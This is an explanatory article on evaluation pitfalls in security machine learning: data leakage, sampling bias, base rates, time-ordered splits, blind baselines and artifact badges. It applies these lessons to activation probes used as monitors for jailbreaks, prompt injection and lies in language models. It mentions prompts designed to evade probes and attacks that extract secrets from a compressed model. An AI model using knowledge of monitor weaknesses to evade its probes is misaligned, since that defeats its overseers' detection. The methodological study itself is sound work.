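Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks on shifted data, for example after translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations generalised better than the SAE probe, perhaps partly because the SAE probe relied on shortcuts. One SAE probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features responds to objects used in scientific experiments, according to its automatic description. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged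 most relevant raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a question-answering task.

Kantamneni and colleagues obtained a similar result for two other reported advantages of SAEs, finding faults in datasets and detecting properties spread over several tokens. SAEs looked promising at first, but simpler methods did as well once the team had improved the baselines. The broader claim that SAE features give probes an advantage failed, but the earlier papers' numbers may well be correct, since this kind of test doesn't try to reproduce them. The team was separate from Bricken and colleagues, who had suggested several of the uses it tested. Its results cover only the SAEs available for two models.

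## Replication rules in security machine learning

Researchers in computer security questioned high detection scores long before anyone used probes as monitors. Arp, Quiring and colleagues note in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) that critiques of tests for network intrusion detectors began about two decades earlier. Malware and intrusion data, like malicious prompts, tend to produce inflated scores because malicious and benign samples usually come from different sources, attackers keep changing their methods, and real attacks are rare.

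AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 11 million Android apps, combines apps from different sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google's official store, but about 70% of the apps that ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores. If an experimenter samples malware and benign apps without regard to origin, the store will largely predict the label.

Arp and colleagues measured the effect with DREBIN, a malware detector. They trained it on 10,000 benign apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with malware from Google's store. The share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address of Google's store. Malware that gets past Google's screening may also be harder to recognise, so the shortcut may not explain the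 whole drop.

### The ten pitfalls

Arp and colleagues sorted such errors into ten pitfalls, several of which overlap with Kapoor and Narayanan's types of leakage. They looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. The table gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present. The figures come from a shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024). The last column adds an example from probing.

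| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers | Example in probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem | 60% | Using a few public benchmarks to stand for all user traffic |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% | Labelling correct answers as lies because the prompt asked for deception |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would be unavailable in practice | 57% | Putting rewordings of one prompt on both sides of the split |
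| Spurious correlations | An unrelated cue separates the classes | 20% | Treating an email layout as a sign of an attack |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test set | 10% | Picking the layer by test score |
| Inappropriate baseline | Simple or existing methods are missing from the comparison | 20% | Leaving out a text-only classifier |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The metric doesn't fit the application | 33% | Reporting only AUROC for a monitor |
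| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare positives are | 10% | Calling a 1% false positive rate low without asking how common attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | All tests take place under artificial conditions | 47% | Testing a lie detector only on instructed lies |
| Inappropriate threat model | The tests ignore attackers who adapt | 17% | Leaving out prompts designed to evade the probe |

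Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%, including partial cases. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The team picked the 30 papers by hand, so these percentages don't describe security research as a whole. The reviewers also gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so they may have missed some cases. Of the 135 paper authors the team surveyed, 49 replied, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work.

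All ten pitfalls can affect a probe used as a monitor. The last three matter much less for a study of what a model represents, because nobody will use the probe in such a study to raise alarms.

Arp and colleagues also tested how misleading an evaluation without a baseline can be. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, had an AUROC of 0.984, and a linear classifier that used runs of three tokens had 0.986. At a 2.9% false positive rate, however, the linear classifier caught 96.3% of the flawed snippets and the network caught 81.8%. The dataset contained obvious cues. For example, 115 of the 116 text buffers with 32 entries were in code without a flaw.

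Their second case was Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each network packet. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the attack traffic at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune. The recorded attack had caused a conspicuous jump in traffic. Arp and colleagues point out that the result shows only that this recording can't justify a complex detector, not that counting packets would catch a real attack.

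Another experiment tested classifiers that identify a program's author from coding style. The dataset contained programs by 204 contest entrants, who often pasted in personal templates that included code they never used. Deleting the unused code from the test programs reduced accuracy by 48%. After retraining without that code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The original classifiers had therefore relied on the unused template code, even though the remaining code identified the author almost as well.

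### Time-ordered splits and realistic class ratios

A random split mixes old and new malware in both training and test data, so a detector may train on variants of attacks that did not yet exist when the test samples appeared. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules to prevent this and related problems:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
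2. Malicious and benign samples in each test period must come from the same time window. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware. For Android, they settled on 10%, based on estimates from 6% to 18.8%.

They applied these rules to DREBIN and MaMaDroid, another Android malware detector, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The table shows how the split and the class ratio affected F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with the share of malware caught. Within each column, the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

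| Split | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten folds | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The last column hardly changes because a high F1 is easy to get when most apps are malware. A rule that labeled every app as malware would have an F1 of 0.95 on a test set with 90% malware and 0.18 on one with 10%. The paper that introduced MaMaDroid reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware.

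Some of the drop with the time-ordered split may also come from having less training data. Those detectors trained on apps from a single year, whereas each round of the random split trained on nine tenths of the apps from all three years.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues compute F1 for each month and take the area under the resulting curve. For N monthly scores f₁ to f_N, this area under time is

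AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, for instance, give (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a deep neural network with DREBIN's features 0.64. Under a random split, the network and DREBIN had looked about equally good, while the best scores in the original papers had favoured MaMaDroid. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that performance may vary over time even if the developer keeps retraining the detector.

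For a probe, the rules would mean training on jailbreaks from before a cutoff date and testing on later ones, with benign prompts from the same two periods. Combining jailbreaks from 2023 with chat logs from 2025 would break the second rule, because the logs mention newer products and events. The third rule matters for accuracy, precision and F1, but not for AUROC or the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which don't depend on the class ratio.

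### Base rates

Even a probe with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 benign inputs. The probe catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are true is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. If π is the share of attacks, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the general formula is

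precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The same probe would have 99% precision on a test set that is half attacks. Arp and colleagues recommend precision for detecting rare events but warn that it misleads when the test set contains too many positives.

For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% with no loss of detection. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an experimenter would need to test about 32,000 benign prompts and get no false alarms. Few test sets in probe research come close to this size.

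The probe can still be useful at 0.9% precision because it reduces a million inputs to about 10,100, which a slower and more accurate classifier could then check. That precision would be a serious problem if every alarm blocked a user or went to a human reviewer.

### A malware detector on new data

Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, show that a detector with a near-perfect AUROC can still perform poorly at low false positive rates. They trained Windows malware detectors on two public datasets, EMBER and BODMAS, then tested them on four others. The table shows results for the detector that did best on the original test set.

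| Test data | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as training | 0.998 | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM (threats from 2022) | 0.998 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO (tools for simulated attacks) | 0.977 | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M (large general collection) | 0.949 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS (disguised malware) | 0.550 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

On SOREL-20M, the detector has an AUROC of 0.949 but detects only 35.5% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Vieira and colleagues attribute the losses to changes in domain and time and to disguised code. Time probably isn't the main cause on SOREL-20M, because its files come from roughly the same years as the training data, and the detector did well on the newer TRITIUM files. A detector evaluated on a time-ordered split therefore still needs a test on files from other sources.

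The F1 score on ERMDS was 0.837 even though the ranking was close to chance. A detector that flagged every file would score about the same if malware made up 72% of the dataset. The paper's dataset table lists 72% of the files as benign, but the benign and malware columns are probably swapped, because an F1 this high is impossible with that ranking unless malware is the larger class.

Adding ERMDS to the training data worsened results on SOREL-20M, much as extra injection datasets had hurt Fomin's probe on LLMail. The best detector trained on the enlarged set had an AUROC of 0.654 on SOREL-20M and caught 6.0% of malware at a 1% false positive rate.

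The benchmark may also partly explain the high scores on the original data. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines, including the single-feature rule 1R, did well on malware benchmarks. They also found that dominant features bias classification, and analysed the dominant features in EMBER in detail.

### Membership inference and blind baselines

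A membership inference attack predicts whether a text was in a model's training data, for instance to detect the use of copyrighted books. Many attacks use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text. To test an attack, researchers need members (texts from the training data) and comparable non-members. Developers rarely publish a random held-out sample, so researchers often use texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members, which means that a text's date predicts its label.

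Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that use only the text and never query the model. On all eight datasets they examined, these classifiers scored higher than the best published attack.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detected at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
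| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Detected at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Detected at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Detected at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Detected at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

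In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. A rule that only checked whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 detected 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, more than the best attack did. A classifier trained on word counts detected 94.7%.

On three of the datasets, the blind classifier leads by less than one percentage point, which could be noise. The word-based classifiers also had an advantage over attacks that apply a fixed formula to the model's probabilities, because they trained on labelled members and non-members from the same dataset. When Das and colleagues repeated the BookMIA test with no author in both the training and test sets, the blind classifier's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880. BookMIA is still flawed, because a classifier that ignores the model should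 score 0.5 on a sound test.

Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no information about whether models leak their training data. This conclusion follows from the results, although the results don't prove that the attacks relied on dates or vocabulary. The same reasoning applies to a probe that does no better than a text-only baseline.

Attempts to repair such datasets afterwards had limited success. According to Das and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues (2024) compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023 to minimise the time gap, but the March papers were still about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase tied to a conference deadline. LAION-MI, a dataset of image captions, contains members and non-members selected to be hard for a classifier to separate on average, but unusual captions still revealed the label.

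Later benchmarks avoid the problem by using models whose training data are public. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes one that takes members from the training set of the Pile, a large public text collection, and non-members from its test set. Existing attacks often did little better than guessing on this benchmark. A test of memorisation should minimise the differences between members and non-members, though critics objected that this setup does so deliberately.

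*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of a model saved partway through training. Texts the model had processed by then are members, and texts it processed later are non-members. Both come from the same distribution, so neither date nor topic should predict the label. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers several training stages of the open model OLMo 2. It matches members and non-members on three characteristics and filters the non-members by searching the training corpus. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so researchers can measure how an attack's score changes when the groups differ.

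### Artifact badges

Security conferences also try to improve reliability by checking artifacts, the code and data behind accepted papers. USENIX Security awards three artifact badges, and ACM, which organises the CCS security conference, defines five.

| Badge | Used by | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Available | USENIX Security, ACM | Anyone can retrieve the artifact from a permanent public archive |
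| Functional | USENIX Security, ACM | The artifact is documented and complete, and it runs |
| Reusable | ACM | Its quality and documentation make it easy for others to build on |
| Reproduced | USENIX Security, ACM | Other people obtained the main results with the authors' artifact |
| Replicated | ACM | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' artifact |

Olszewski and colleagues (2023), in *"Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility"*, examined nearly 750 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. This took more than eight person-years, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). The team could run 46% of the artifacts that authors had provided, and 20% reproduced the published results. If both percentages refer to the same set of artifacts, more than half of those that ran gave different results.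 The survey wasn't limited to papers with badges, so it doesn't show how often artifacts with badges fail.

None of the badges requires a check for leakage or shortcuts. Pendlebury and colleagues replicated the baseline results of DREBIN and MaMaDroid before showing that both depended on unrealistic splits and class ratios. Arp and colleagues also praised the detectors in their case studies as reproducible. A probe with a leaky split could therefore receive the "reproduced" badge, and even the "replicated" badge if the second team used the same flawed design.

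### Rules for language models and probes

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach of Arp and colleagues to security research on language models. It checks 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances of these pitfalls.

Data leakage was at least likely in 65% of the papers. For more than half of these, the reviewers inferred leakage without direct evidence, for example because the test data were online before the model's training cutoff. In their own experiment on detecting vulnerable code, adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase was almost proportional to the share leaked. Spurious correlations affected 31% of the papers. Evertz and colleagues cite earlier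 work in which language models with top benchmark scores could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. These are contrast pairs, like malicious prompts and their harmless rewrites.

The most common pitfall was an incomplete description of the model. It was fully present in 74% of the papers, and none of them discussed it. The missing details can change results considerably. When Evertz and colleagues reran a hate speech detector with three versions of GPT-4, the share of hateful posts it caught ranged from 41% to 82%. Compressing the weights also changed the results for one copy of CodeLlama 7B, which revealed a secret in 18% of attacks in its original form and in 70% when compressed to two bits per weight. A probe reads activations that depend on those weights, so anyone replicating it needs the exact model version and compression level.

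Another pitfall is generalising from one model to others without testing them, which Evertz and colleagues found in 47% of the papers. Fomin's Llama and Qwen probes gave opposite results on the InjecAgent attacks, so the same risk applies to probes.

Neither list of pitfalls was written for probes, and no conference or research group seems to have adopted a badge or checklist specifically for them. A probe paper can earn the general badges, and researchers can follow recommendations such as the four reporting items from Liang and colleagues, but no rule requires them to run a text-only baseline or hold out whole datasets.

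Such a requirement would add little work to artifact evaluation. Storing one activation of 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of Fomin's 105,000 prompts takes less than 1 GB. If the authors supplied these files with each prompt's text, label and source, a committee could retrain the probe with each dataset held out in turn and compare it with a word-count classifier, without running the language model.
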